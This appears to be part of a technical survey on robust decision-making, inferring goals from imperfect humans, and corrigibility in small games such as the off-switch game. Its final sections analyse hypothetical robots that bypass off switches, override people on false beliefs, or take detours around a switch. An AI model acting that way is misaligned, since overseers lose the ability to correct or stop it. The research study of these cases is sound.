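3. This is a small problem about a single probability distribution, and a computer can solve it for each action in turn.
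4. The policy takes the action whose worst case is best. This gives the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\left[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

5. $V$ appears on both sides, so the computer starts from any guess and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest error by a factor of at least $\gamma$, and the guesses converge to the only solution.

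In the speculation game from the previous section, the optimal policy for a model that misplaced 0.5% of the probability was to speculate, which earned 34.1 instead of 100. Suppose the designer keeps this wrong model but lets nature move 0.5% of the probability after either action. If the player plays safe, nature doubles the risk of ruin to 1%, so playing safe is worth $1 + 0.99 \times 0.99V$. If the player speculates, nature replaces the jackpot with ruin, so speculating is worth $0.51 + 0.99 \times 0.995V$. The solution is $V = 50.25$, the value of playing safe, while speculating is worth 50.01. The robust policy therefore plays safe and in reality earns 100, about twice its guarantee.

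The extra computation is often modest. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) reports practically no extra computation for sets based on relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. In Iyengar's experiments with a different kind of set, the robust calculation took 8.8 seconds instead of 4.7 on random problems with 500 states, and 650 seconds instead of 136 with 2,000 states.

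### When nature's choices are linked

Letting nature choose separately for each action can make the guarantee too pessimistic. Suppose a woman and her assistant build at the same moment. She lays a block on the north or the south side, and the assistant lays a row that is worth 10 on her side and 0 on the other. If nature can choose her behaviour separately for each of the assistant's actions, she always builds on the side the assistant did not choose, and the guarantee is 0. But she could not do this in practice, because she cannot see the assistant's move. Under *s-rectangularity*, nature still chooses separately for each state, but must choose one behaviour for her that holds whatever the assistant does. The assistant can then guarantee an average of 5 by tossing a coin to pick a side. Wiesemann and colleagues showed that the state-by-state method still works for such sets, although the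 best policy may have to randomize.

A person's habits also carry over from one state to another. Suppose she builds on the north side with the same probability $p$ in two successive rounds, where $p$ is between 0.3 and 0.7. An assistant that bets on north and then on south, for 10 per correct bet, earns $10p + 10(1-p) = 10$ on average whatever $p$ is. A rectangular uncertainty set allows $p$ to be 0.3 in the first round and 0.7 in the second, which lowers the worst-case average for the same bets to 6. The robust assistant would therefore choose a guaranteed payment of 8 over the bets.

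A set that keeps the link between the rounds avoids this mistake, but it is no longer rectangular. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that such sets have no robust Bellman equation that can be solved by applying it repeatedly. Even finding the worst case of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large instances. Grand-Clément explains this with a game where only the starting state pays a reward and the set links the transitions out of all states. The worst case keeps the player away from the start for as long as possible, and the longest guaranteed absence is a tour that visits every other state once before returning. Computing the worst case therefore requires determining whether such a tour exists, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

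Some questions about rectangular sets are also unsettled. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, study sets described by linear inequalities. If nature chooses separately for each state and action, a computer can find the worst case of a fixed policy in polynomial time. For s-rectangular sets, they prove only that a moderate amount of memory is enough to decide whether some policy reaches a given guarantee, so the running time could still be exponential.

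### Choosing the set

Designers usually build an uncertainty set from data. They estimate the probabilities from recordings and include all values within a confidence region around the estimate. If the region contains the true probabilities with probability 95%, the robust policy achieves its guaranteed return with at least that probability. Iyengar advises against some popular shapes, such as a fixed margin on every entry, because they have no basis in statistical theory, so the designer has no principled way to choose their size.

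In the A/B game, suppose the designer watches the woman work and records no errors. After 50 turns, the 95% upper limit on her error rate is 5.8%, and the robust choice is B. After 100 turns, the limit is 3.0%, and the robust choice is A. The choice changes from B to A at 65 turns. The calculation assumes that her turns are independent and that her error rate never changes, so it accounts for the limited number of turns observed but not for the possibility that she will make more errors next week because she is tired.

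Iyengar also measured how much reward robust policies give up in random problems where the decision is when to stop a process. Robust policies built for 95% confidence earned about 15% less than the ordinary optimal policy when the estimated probabilities were exactly right. Under the worst probabilities in the set they were designed for, they earned more than 2.5 times as much. They were certain to do at least as well in that second comparison, because the test used the same sets for which they were optimal. The 15% loss is more informative, though it comes from only three simulated problems.

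Several remedies for over-caution change the uncertainty set. Grand-Clément covers sets in which the transition probabilities may differ from the estimate in only a limited number of states, and others in which a few common factors determine the transitions in every state. These sets describe a person with stable habits better than a rectangular set does, but the resulting problems are harder to solve in general.

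Another remedy, used in *Regret Based Robust Solutions for Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2015), is to base robustness on regret instead of the worst return. In the A/B game with error rates up to 10%, B has a regret of 5 if the woman makes no errors, and A has a regret of 6 if she errs 10% of the time. An assistant that plays A with probability 5/11 never has an expected regret above about 2.7. It earns 7.3 with a perfect partner and 2.3 with one who errs 10% of the time, so it gives up some of B's guaranteed return for part of A's higher return with a perfect partner.

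### Penalties and randomness

A robust policy can also arise from an ordinary optimization with a penalty. If nature may choose any distribution within L1 distance $\rho$ of the estimate $\hat{p}$, it moves $\rho/2$ of the probability from the best outcome to the worst. Provided the best outcome has that much probability to lose, the worst-case value is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat{p}}[V] - \frac{\rho}{2}\left(\max V - \min V\right)$$

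In the A/B game with an estimated error rate of 5% and $\rho = 0.1$, A is worth $4.5 - 0.05 \times 110 = -1$, which is the worst case from the table. B's payoff is the same in every case, so it has no penalty. For a different distance, Iyengar derives a penalty proportional to the standard deviation of $V$. Machine-learning researchers call such penalties *regularization* and often use them without explicitly solving a robust problem.

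*Maximum-entropy* reinforcement learning uses a different regularizer, a bonus of $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. A policy that has learned several routes to a goal may still get there when something blocks one of them. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) proved in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that this method maximizes a lower bound on a worst-case return. The size of the uncertainty set is at least the policy's total entropy over an episode, so a larger $\alpha$ gives more protection.

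Under the theorem, protecting a reward $r$ against changes in the transition probabilities requires training on a different, more pessimistic reward, which includes the logarithm of $r$ and a term for the randomness of the environment. That term is hard to compute unless the randomness is the same everywhere. The theorem's uncertainty set also differs from the standard ones, and Eysenbach and Levine leave open whether the protection extends to those.

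In one of their experiments, a simulated robot learned to insert a peg in a hole, and a search then found the most damaging displacement of the hole. Standard and maximum-entropy policies both handled small displacements. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) reports a similar trade-off on two simulated control tasks. Policies trained with more entropy regularization received less reward, but they withstood random disturbances to their actions better.

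Maximum-entropy optimization makes the assistant hedge in the same way whichever part of its model is doubtful. In the A/B game, suppose the assistant believes the human is perfect, so that A is worth 10 and B is worth 5. It then chooses like a Boltzmann-rational agent with temperature $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ it plays A 99.3% of the time and is almost as exposed to her mistakes as it would be without the entropy term. At $\alpha = 10$ it plays A 62% of the time and earns 1.3 on average if she errs 10% of the time. It would choose the same way if her reliability were certain and another part of the model were in doubt.

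### Robust policies in simulators

Large simulated tasks have too many states for an exact solution, so robust reinforcement learning relies on approximations. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 robust algorithms with 6 standard ones on walking, manipulation, navigation and driving tasks. Some of the robust algorithms approximate a worst-case Bellman update, while others train against a simulated adversary or on varied data. Chen and colleagues tested the trained policies, without further training, under 220 perturbations. They scored performance on a scale where 0 and 100 are fixed reference returns for each task. The robust group led by 10.3 points at the mildest of four perturbation levels and by 5.1 at the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the perturbations grew.

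Algorithms did not reliably perform best under the perturbations they were designed for. One built to withstand false observations also performed best when the perturbation altered the robot's actions. Combined perturbations reduced performance more than any single one. Under realistic mixtures of changed physics, delays and other faults, the strongest algorithms scored less than half of what they had scored without perturbations.

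Chen and colleagues also tested a policy that controls a robot from camera images. The policy kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity but only 33% under the strongest image blur. An uncertainty set that covered only physics would not have revealed this weakness. A policy can also score well and still be unsafe. Two algorithms performed equally well at opening a drawer, but one stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

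Finding the worst case in such tests requires a search. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests each method in each environment against 2,328 trained attackers, because the attacks are sensitive to their configuration. A policy that withstands a few attackers may have faced only weak ones. The choice of perturbation can also bias the results. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies torso mass and friction in a hopping robot, following an earlier paper's choices to avoid favouring its own method. *OmniPiano* (2026) tests simulated piano-playing hands under changes in gravity, friction and starting position, and with corrupted observations, actions and rewards. All these benchmarks perturb bodies, sensors and signals, but none changes how a human partner behaves.

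### When nature is a person

The framework fits a person with a fixed way of acting, because her behaviour is part of the transition probabilities, but it only partly fits a person who adapts to the assistant. Nature sees the policy before it chooses, so the guarantee covers any reaction that stays within the set. But a set built from recordings covers what she did with an earlier assistant, or with none. Suppose she erred 3% of the time in the recordings, and the designer allows up to 4%. When the assistant plays A, she comes to rely on it and pays less attention, so her error rate rises to 12%, which is outside the set. The average return is then −3.2. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes adversaries by the information they can use, including those that respond to the whole history of play. A person who learns can respond to that history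 too, but she isn't trying to lower the return.

A partner who shares the reward has reason to be most careful where mistakes would lose the most reward, but the worst-case model puts her mistakes exactly there. The designer could exclude this behaviour by admitting only Boltzmann-rational people with $\beta$ of at least 0.5. At stakes of 110, everyone in that set is practically perfect, and the assistant plays A. But the boundary of the set then depends on the idealized normative assumption again. If she errs 10% of the time regardless of the stakes, she falls outside the set and the guarantee fails.

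Worst-case policies may also gain little from learning about a person. Grand-Clément gives an example in which a player repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a reward and the other never does, but the player does not know which is which. A policy with memory tries one at random and then sticks with whichever works. At $\gamma = 0.9$ this guarantees 4.29, against 2.37 for the best policy without memory. If the set of possible cases also contains every mixture of the two, the advantage disappears, because the set then includes a case where both actions succeed half the time and there is nothing to learn. Adding the mixtures as a precaution may therefore harm an assistant that has to find out what someone wants, since it relies on the difference between the cases.

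Finally, a policy with a high worst-case return can still leave the person worse off than she would be without the assistant. Suppose she would earn 20 alone if she is skilled and 0 if she is not, while an assistant that takes over earns 5 either way. Maximizing the worst-case return makes the assistant take over, so a skilled person loses 15. If the designer instead maximizes the worst-case gain over no assistance, the assistant stays out, because taking over has a worst case of −15 and staying out has one of 0. As long as staying out is an option and the real person is in the set the designer considers, a policy chosen this way cannot leave her worse off on average. But an unskilled person then gets no help and misses the 5 that the assistant could have earned for her.

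## Inferring goals from people who do not choose rationally: theorems and simulations

A robust policy allows for a range of possible people, but an assistant that serves one particular person has to find out what she wants. Ng and Russell gave this task, called inverse reinforcement learning, its standard form in 2000. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts their argument that a reward often describes behaviour far more compactly than a policy does. A reward is also more useful in new surroundings. An assistant that knows a woman wants stone floors can plan for a house she has never worked in, where a record of her movements would be little help.

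The assistant's model of a person, or *behavioural model*, gives the policy she would follow for each reward she might have. The assistant looks for rewards under which the model predicts the behaviour it saw. Most methods assume that people choose optimally or with Boltzmann noise. Even someone who chooses well can break this assumption, for instance by acting to teach the assistant. If she has a systematic bias that the model lacks, the assistant can only explain her behaviour by changing its view of her goal, so it pursues the wrong goal just as competently.

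### A short-sighted person read as far-sighted

In an invented example, a woman can have a wooden floor now or a stone floor five steps later. She values stone at 10 and wood at 6, but each step of waiting shrinks a reward by a fifth ($\gamma = 0.8$), so stone is worth only $10 \times 0.8^5 = 3.3$ to her when she decides. The assistant assumes that she barely discounts later rewards ($\gamma = 0.99$). It initially gives equal probability to her preferring stone, with the values above, and to her preferring wood, with the two values swapped. It correctly assumes that she chooses with Boltzmann noise at $\beta = 1$.

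| | If she is far-sighted | If she is short-sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a stone lover chooses wood | 2.9% | 93.8% |
| Chance that a wood lover chooses wood | 98.7% | 99.97% |
| Belief that she prefers wood, after she chooses it once | 97.1% | 51.6% |

She very probably chooses wood. For a far-sighted stone lover this would be a rare slip, so Bayes' rule gives the assistant a belief of

$$\frac{0.987}{0.987 + 0.029} = 0.971$$

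that she prefers wood. With the right discount factor, it would have learned almost nothing, because short-sighted people choose wood whichever they like better.

More data of the same kind strengthens the mistake. Suppose she chooses wood ten times, and then a delivery of stone removes the delay. On her own, she would now choose stone 98% of the time, for an average value to her of 9.9 per floor. The assistant lays wood, which is worth 6 to her. It leaves her worse off by repeating her biased choice in rooms where her bias would have done no harm. She can object by choosing stone herself, but she would have to do so nine times before the assistant considered it more likely that she prefers stone to wood.

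With two materials this harm is undirected, because more computing power would not change the choice. It could become adversarial if there were a thousand materials, because a better search would find the floor that scores highest under the inferred taste. If that taste is the reverse of hers, that is the floor she would like least.

### A small error with a large effect

The short-sighted woman behaves very differently from the model. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied what happens when the model is nearly right. They measured the model's error by relative entropy, usually called the *KL divergence*. This is the average, over the person's real actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between each action's true probability and its probability under the model. It is 0 for a perfect model and about 3.1 in the floor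 example. Their learner infers the reward parameters that make the observed actions most likely, and they measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters.

Their first theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, any human model and any set of observed actions. It shows that there is always a human who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every state and for every reward, but whose reward the learner infers with more than half the largest possible squared error.

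They illustrate this with a person who picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and earns $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$. She prefers low numbers if $\theta$ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. She follows the Boltzmann model exactly unless $\theta$ is below 0.001, when a quirk makes her a billion times likelier to pick numbers in a tiny window around 1. If she has this quirk and picks 1, the learner infers that $\theta$ is about 1, when it is really about 0. Narrowing the window brings her behavior as close to the model as desired. If it is $10^{-12}$ wide, she picks a number in it less than once in a thousand choices. The learner still fails when she does, because it considers only how likely the observed action is, and the model gets that probability wrong.

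For this to happen, the bias has to sit on the very actions that end up in the data. Hong and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice and look for a condition that excludes it. Their condition is *strong log-concavity*: as a function of the reward parameters, the logarithm of each action's probability must have a single peak and curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Roughly, once an action has begun to lose favour as the parameter rises, it cannot regain it. If this holds for both the real policy $\pi^*$ and the assumed policy $\tilde\pi$, then

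$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\right]$$

where $\theta^*$ is the true parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one. The left side averages over possible data sets and the right side over the states that the person visits. The squared error is therefore at most linear in the model's error, but to halve the guaranteed distance itself, a designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter. If behaviour barely depends on the goal, $c$ is small and the bound is weak.

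The condition can fail even without any bias. Hong and colleagues give an example of a nine-cell grid in which moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Their bounds for particular biases can also be very loose. In the floor example, the upper bound on the divergence for short-sightedness is 3,800, about a thousand times the actual value.

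Experiments by Hong and colleagues give a better idea of what is typical. In three small grids, a simulated person could walk past lava to a goal of unknown value or stop at a nearer, less valuable point. The researchers gradually made this person more short-sighted, or more inclined to underestimate the risk of stumbling. In the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of a pilot who misjudged the engines or was still learning. In every case, the error in the inferred reward grew with the divergence, but less than proportionally.

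Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate all ten, then moved the assumed model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. The inferred position of the landing pad became more accurate as they did so, with no sign that a small error in the model caused a large one in the reward. In all these tests, the reward was a single unknown number, and each test followed one path between a good model and a bad one. The results suggest that sudden failures are uncommon along such paths, but nobody searched for the worst case.

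### Which mistakes leave the goal intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, determined exactly which errors in a behavioural model are harmless when the learner has unlimited data. An error is harmless by their weaker standard if the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward, and by their stricter standard if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

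A learner that assumes perfect rationality tolerates no error by either standard. One that assumes Boltzmann choice finds the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and, in each state, takes the best actions most often. The noise can otherwise follow any pattern. This explains the error with the floors, where stone was the best choice judged at $\gamma = 0.99$ but wood was the most frequent. The condition also fails for someone who miscounts and always builds her walls one block too high.

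By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann learner tolerates only a wrong $\beta$. Behaviour depends only on $\beta$ times the reward, so a wrong $\beta$ changes only the scale of the inferred reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about rewards used in new environments. It also shows that if a slightly different reward would explain the expert's behaviour, the learned reward does about as well in those environments as the expert would. But the learner tolerates a wrong $\beta$ only if it can rescale the reward. The block-building assistant in the first section could not, because its list of goals had fixed values, and it drew near-certain conclusions from single blocks when its $\beta$ was too high.

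No standard model tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities by either criterion. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2022 that it would give one. The 2024 paper uses a distance between rewards that is 0 if both rank all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. However small the error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

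Their proof moves reward between an earlier and a later step, as a loan does. Suppose a woman can borrow 990 now and repay 1,000 one step later, or decline, which is worth 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the loan is worth $990 - 990 = 0$, so she should decline. If she acts on $\gamma = 0.98$, it looks worth $990 - 980 = 10$, and she almost always accepts. An assistant that assumes 0.99 concludes that borrowing is good for her and arranges more of it. Each loan leaves her only 1 worse off than declining, but that is the most she could lose in this choice.

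These are worst-case results, so a single pair of rewards that the learner could confuse is enough to rule out a guarantee, however strange those rewards are. Skalse and Abate note that excluding implausible rewards might restore some guarantees, provided the true reward is not excluded. The loan example suggests that this will not always be easy, since large sums that nearly cancel are common in ordinary life.

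They also criticize the way Hong and colleagues measured errors in the reward. Two rewards can have almost the same parameters and rank all policies in opposite orders, or have very different parameters and differ only in scale. The linear bound limits the error in the parameters, but an assistant that acts on the inferred reward may still do badly. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small differences between rewards, so they could not bound the loss in performance without knowing where the assistant would work.

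### Options the person never considered

A person can also choose well, but from fewer options than the robot assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping catches her eye and she doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts on the same shelf. A robot that thinks she compared the two infers that she likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts. But her choice is no evidence of her tastes, since she would have bought the only packet she noticed whatever they were.

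Freedman and colleagues sort such errors into five classes, by how the robot's list of options differs from the person's and by whether the person's list includes the best option from the two lists combined. They tested each class 24 times in simulated grids with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2. The simulated person demonstrated the best path on her list, and the robot inferred her reward from it and planned its own path. They measured regret relative to a robot that knew her real list, so regret can be negative.

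| Class | The robot's list | Who considers the best option | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Shorter than hers | Both | 0.04 |
| A2 | Longer than hers | Both | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overlaps with hers | Both | −0.001 |
| B2 | Longer than hers | Only the robot | 0.23 |
| B3 | Overlaps with hers | Only the robot | 2.06 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, because the error usually changed the robot's beliefs too little to alter its plan. The matching figures for A1 and A2 follow from a theorem. Suppose that the person would choose the same option from either list, and that any pair of lists is equally likely to occur in either order. Swapping the lists then turns each loss into an equal gain, so the expected regret is zero. A single error can still do harm, and designers' errors need not be symmetric. A designer who habitually leaves out options always makes the A1 mistake, which on average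 made the robot overconfident.

The danger is concentrated in class B3. In one example, both paths the person considers are long and cross a lot of lava, and she picks the slightly better one. The robot's list contains that path and several better ones but none worse. Since she seems to have passed over every shorter and safer route, the robot concludes that she wants long paths and lava, the opposite of the truth. This is an adversarial failure, because a robot that planned better would choose paths with more lava. The largest regret in the class was 24.7, and that one case accounts for half of the class's mean, so a designer who looked only at the typical result would have missed the problem.

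Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list when in doubt, since a long list is more likely to include options worse than the one the person chose, which makes a complete reversal less likely. This would not help the peanut shopper, whose case belongs to B2. They drew most of their lists at random, so their figures don't show how often each class occurs. One test used a more natural bias, in which the person considers only paths that end at the goal. The robot treated a path that avoided the lava altogether as one she had also rejected, and its regret was 0.67.

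### When a bias is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the robot knows the person's bias. They modeled biases as changes to the ordinary Bellman equation, which does not take a worst case as the robust version does. For example, lowering the discount factor makes the simulated person short-sighted, and raising the probability of good outcomes makes her optimistic. Other changes represented random noise, an illusion of control, aversion to losses, and attention only to the most intense moment of an experience.

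In 20 randomly generated environments, the robot had to identify the person's reward among 64 possibilities. For every kind of bias except loss aversion, there was some strength at which a robot with the correct model learned more from the biased person than from a perfectly rational one.

A driving simulation shows why. The robot watched a driver change lanes and had to infer which of four rewards she had. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much she cared about speed. One who planned only three or five steps ahead also merged if she cared little about speed, but left the road to overtake if she cared a lot. The robot typically gave the true reward a probability of 25% with the far-sighted driver, no better than a guess, and 50% with the most short-sighted one. With the floors the effect was reversed, because short-sightedness made people with different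 tastes act alike.

Random noise in people's choices can also be informative. A perfectly rational woman who values stone more than wood chooses stone every time, whether the difference in value is small or large. A Boltzmann-rational woman with $\beta = 1$ chooses it 73% of the time if the difference is 1 and 98% of the time if it is 4, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how strong her preference is. Chan and colleagues prove that in some families of problems, rational behaviour reveals nothing about the reward while Boltzmann behaviour identifies it completely.

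The advantage disappears when the robot's model of the person is wrong. When the robot treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than the beliefs it started with. It often did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, and it also did better when it assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness, such as a fixed planning horizon instead of a low discount factor.

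This seems more pessimistic than the results of Hong and colleagues, but the two are compatible. Hong and colleagues started from an accurate model and gradually increased the error, while many of the biases that Chan and colleagues simulated were strong. Chan and colleagues also used a different measure. They scored the robot by the logarithm of the probability it assigned to the true reward, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes like the 97.1% probability the assistant assigned to wood.

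### What simulated biases can and cannot show

Chan and colleagues give two reasons for not testing their theory on people. First, an experimenter cannot give a volunteer exactly one bias, because people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered. Second, there is no independent record of what a volunteer really wants. Experimenters could ask her, but to interpret her answers they would need the model of human error they were trying to test.

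A simulation avoids both problems because the programmer chooses the reward and the bias. It can therefore show how much a method would misjudge someone's goal if she had a particular bias at a particular strength. It can also disprove general claims, such as that rational people are always the most informative. But it cannot show how common or strong a bias is, or what happens when several occur together. For example, a short-sighted woman who is also too optimistic about delivery times might order the stone floor after all.

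Simulated people are also unrealistically consistent. In most of these studies they solve a distorted problem exactly, whereas real people may not plan that way at all. The Lunar Lander recordings partly address this limitation, because the game fixed the goal and inferences could be checked against it. Such a check is possible only when the experimenters already know what people are trying to do, but assistants need to infer goals mainly when nobody has written them down.

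### Learning the bias from data

A designer who tries to infer a person's bias along with their goal, instead of guessing the bias, cannot determine both from behaviour alone. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review a 2018 theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that degenerate solutions always remain, even when simpler explanations are favoured. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example that people are anti-rational and act to satisfy their preferences as little as possible. A woman who always chooses wooden floors may love wood, or she may love stone and choose against her preference, and an assistant cannot tell which from her choices, however many it observes.

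With additional assumptions or data, a learner can choose between explanations that fit a person's choices equally well. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who want a robot to reach the same goal, one of whom wrongly believes that the robot can move through walls. Each person chooses between short stretches of movement, and the learner assumes that she counts both the value within a stretch and the value she expects after it ends. This assumption lets the learner recover the goal even from someone with false beliefs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) studies human ratings of language models and lets the raters' assumed rationality vary from response to response.

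In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, without a behavioural model, using data from tasks with known rewards. They prove that, with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, this method approaches the best possible inference for any kind of behaviour, including gestures. It came close to the highest achievable score on an earlier benchmark of biased demonstrators. But the people it serves must behave like those in the training data. A network trained on people who face short delays could infer the wrong reward for someone who faces a long one. The method also needs a source of known rewards for training.

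*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies someone who is still discovering what she likes, such as a viewer who tries several genres of film before settling on thrillers. It assumes only that her average regret per choice shrinks to zero. A recommender that repeats her latest choice then loses at most one more unit of reward in total than she does. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much she likes each genre, because someone who settles on thrillers behaves the same whether comedies are a close second or she can't stand them. If the thrillers run out, the recommender has no basis for choosing what to offer next. If she instead settles into Boltzmann choice, she keeps watching an occasional comedy, and the recommender can infer how much she likes comedies from how often she watches them.

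## Small games solved exactly: when does an assistant accept correction?

An assistant that has inferred the wrong goal does less damage if the person can still stop it. Whether an optimal assistant lets her stop it depends on its model of her, and researchers can work out the answer exactly in games with only a few moves. They call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off and does not work around their attempts.

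### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot with one possible action. The action is worth $U$ to a woman. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the off switch, for a value of $U$;
- propose the action and wait, after which she either lets it go ahead, for a value of $U$, or switches the robot off, for a value of 0;
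- switch itself off, for a value of 0.

Both players receive the same value. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she allows an action worth $U$. The robot's incentive to defer to her is the expected value of waiting minus that of its better alternative:

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\pi(U)\,U] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\, 0)$$

A rational woman allows the action exactly when $U$ is at least 0. Waiting is then worth the average of $U$ with every negative value replaced by 0, which is at least $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and at least 0. So $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good.

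The result depends on the link between her decision and $U$. If the robot modelled the switch as a random event, like a lightning strike, waiting would be worth only a fraction of $\mathbb{E}[U]$ and the robot would never strictly prefer it. The result also depends on the robot's uncertainty. By a corollary, if the robot is certain of $U$, waiting is optimal only if she is rational. Such a robot learns nothing from her decision, so any chance that she makes a mistake is a reason not to wait.

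Between these extremes, the robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain and less when the human is prone to error. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that drives an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the child is a poor judge of driving, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot simply make every robot as uncertain as possible. Additional uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

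### Two wrong assumptions compared

Suppose that the action is worth +1 with probability 0.8 and −2 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ on average. If the woman makes the wrong decision at rate $q$, deferring to her is worth

$$0.8(1-q) - 0.4q = 0.8 - 1.2q$$

The robot should therefore defer if $q$ is below one third and act at once if it is above. One designer assumes that the person never makes mistakes, and another assumes that her choices are no better than chance.

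| Assumption and resulting policy | Value if she is perfect | Value if $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| She is perfect: defer | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| $q = 0.5$: act at once | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the first designer is wrong, the woman gets 0.2 instead of 0.4. This is a benign failure, since she is still better off than with no robot and she keeps the switch. If the second designer is wrong, she gets 0.4 instead of 0.8. On average she is still better off than with no robot, but in one case out of five the robot does something she would have stopped. This counts as an adversarial failure because the robot overrides her based on a false belief about her.

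In this example it is safer to overestimate the woman's judgment than to underestimate it, especially if the robot is also wrong about the action. Suppose the action is actually bad 80% of the time. Acting at once then loses 1.4 on average, while deferring to a woman who never errs gains 0.2, and deferring to a coin toss halves the loss. The switch helps most when the robot's estimates are wrong, but the robot uses those same estimates to decide whether she needs a switch.

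The comparison of average losses does not hold for all numbers. If the action is good 99% of the time, deferring to a coin toss loses 0.485, while acting without asking a woman who never errs loses only 0.02. The toddler's car is such a case. Deferring also does undirected harm once $q$ exceeds two thirds, as it might if someone deceives her about what the robot is proposing. The game also assumes that switching the robot off is always harmless, which is false for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

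Planning for the worst case does not necessarily make the robot defer. If the designer allows any $q$ from 0 to 0.5 and maximizes the worst-case return, the robot acts at once, because acting guarantees 0.4 and deferring guarantees only 0.2. If the designer instead minimizes the maximum regret, the robot defers.

### When the robot has the wrong values

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot considers the truth possible. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't. (CIRL is the older name for assistance games.) In the paper's example, a robot can choose a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half. The robot doesn't know which kind of person it serves. In 10% of cases, a programmer has also made a sign error, so the robot computes +54 where the true value is −50.

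A robot with the sign error computes that the risky route is worth either 2 or 54, depending on which kind of person the woman is. Both are more than 1, so nothing she tells it can change its choice. The sign error and the bad outcome coincide in 5% of cases, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5 and makes the game a losing one whatever she does. An off switch on the risky route does not help as long as the robot decides for itself whether to obey.

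Carey then tries several repairs:

1. The programmers hard-wire the robot to stop when she says so. She tells it to take the safe route, and she switches it off if it takes the risky one. A working robot earns 1 and a faulty one 0, for an average of 0.9.
2. If there is a detour on which the switch doesn't work, the faulty robot takes it, and the game is a losing one again.
3. The programmers add a large reward for being switched off. Now the working robots switch off too, and nobody gains anything.
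4. The programmers pay the robot exactly what it expected to earn by continuing. It then accepts the switch if the detour costs slightly more than the direct route, but avoids it if the detour pays slightly more, for instance because the robot can use the parts of the switch for something else.

A faulty robot that plans better will find more detours, so this failure is adversarial in the sense that a stronger optimizer does more damage.

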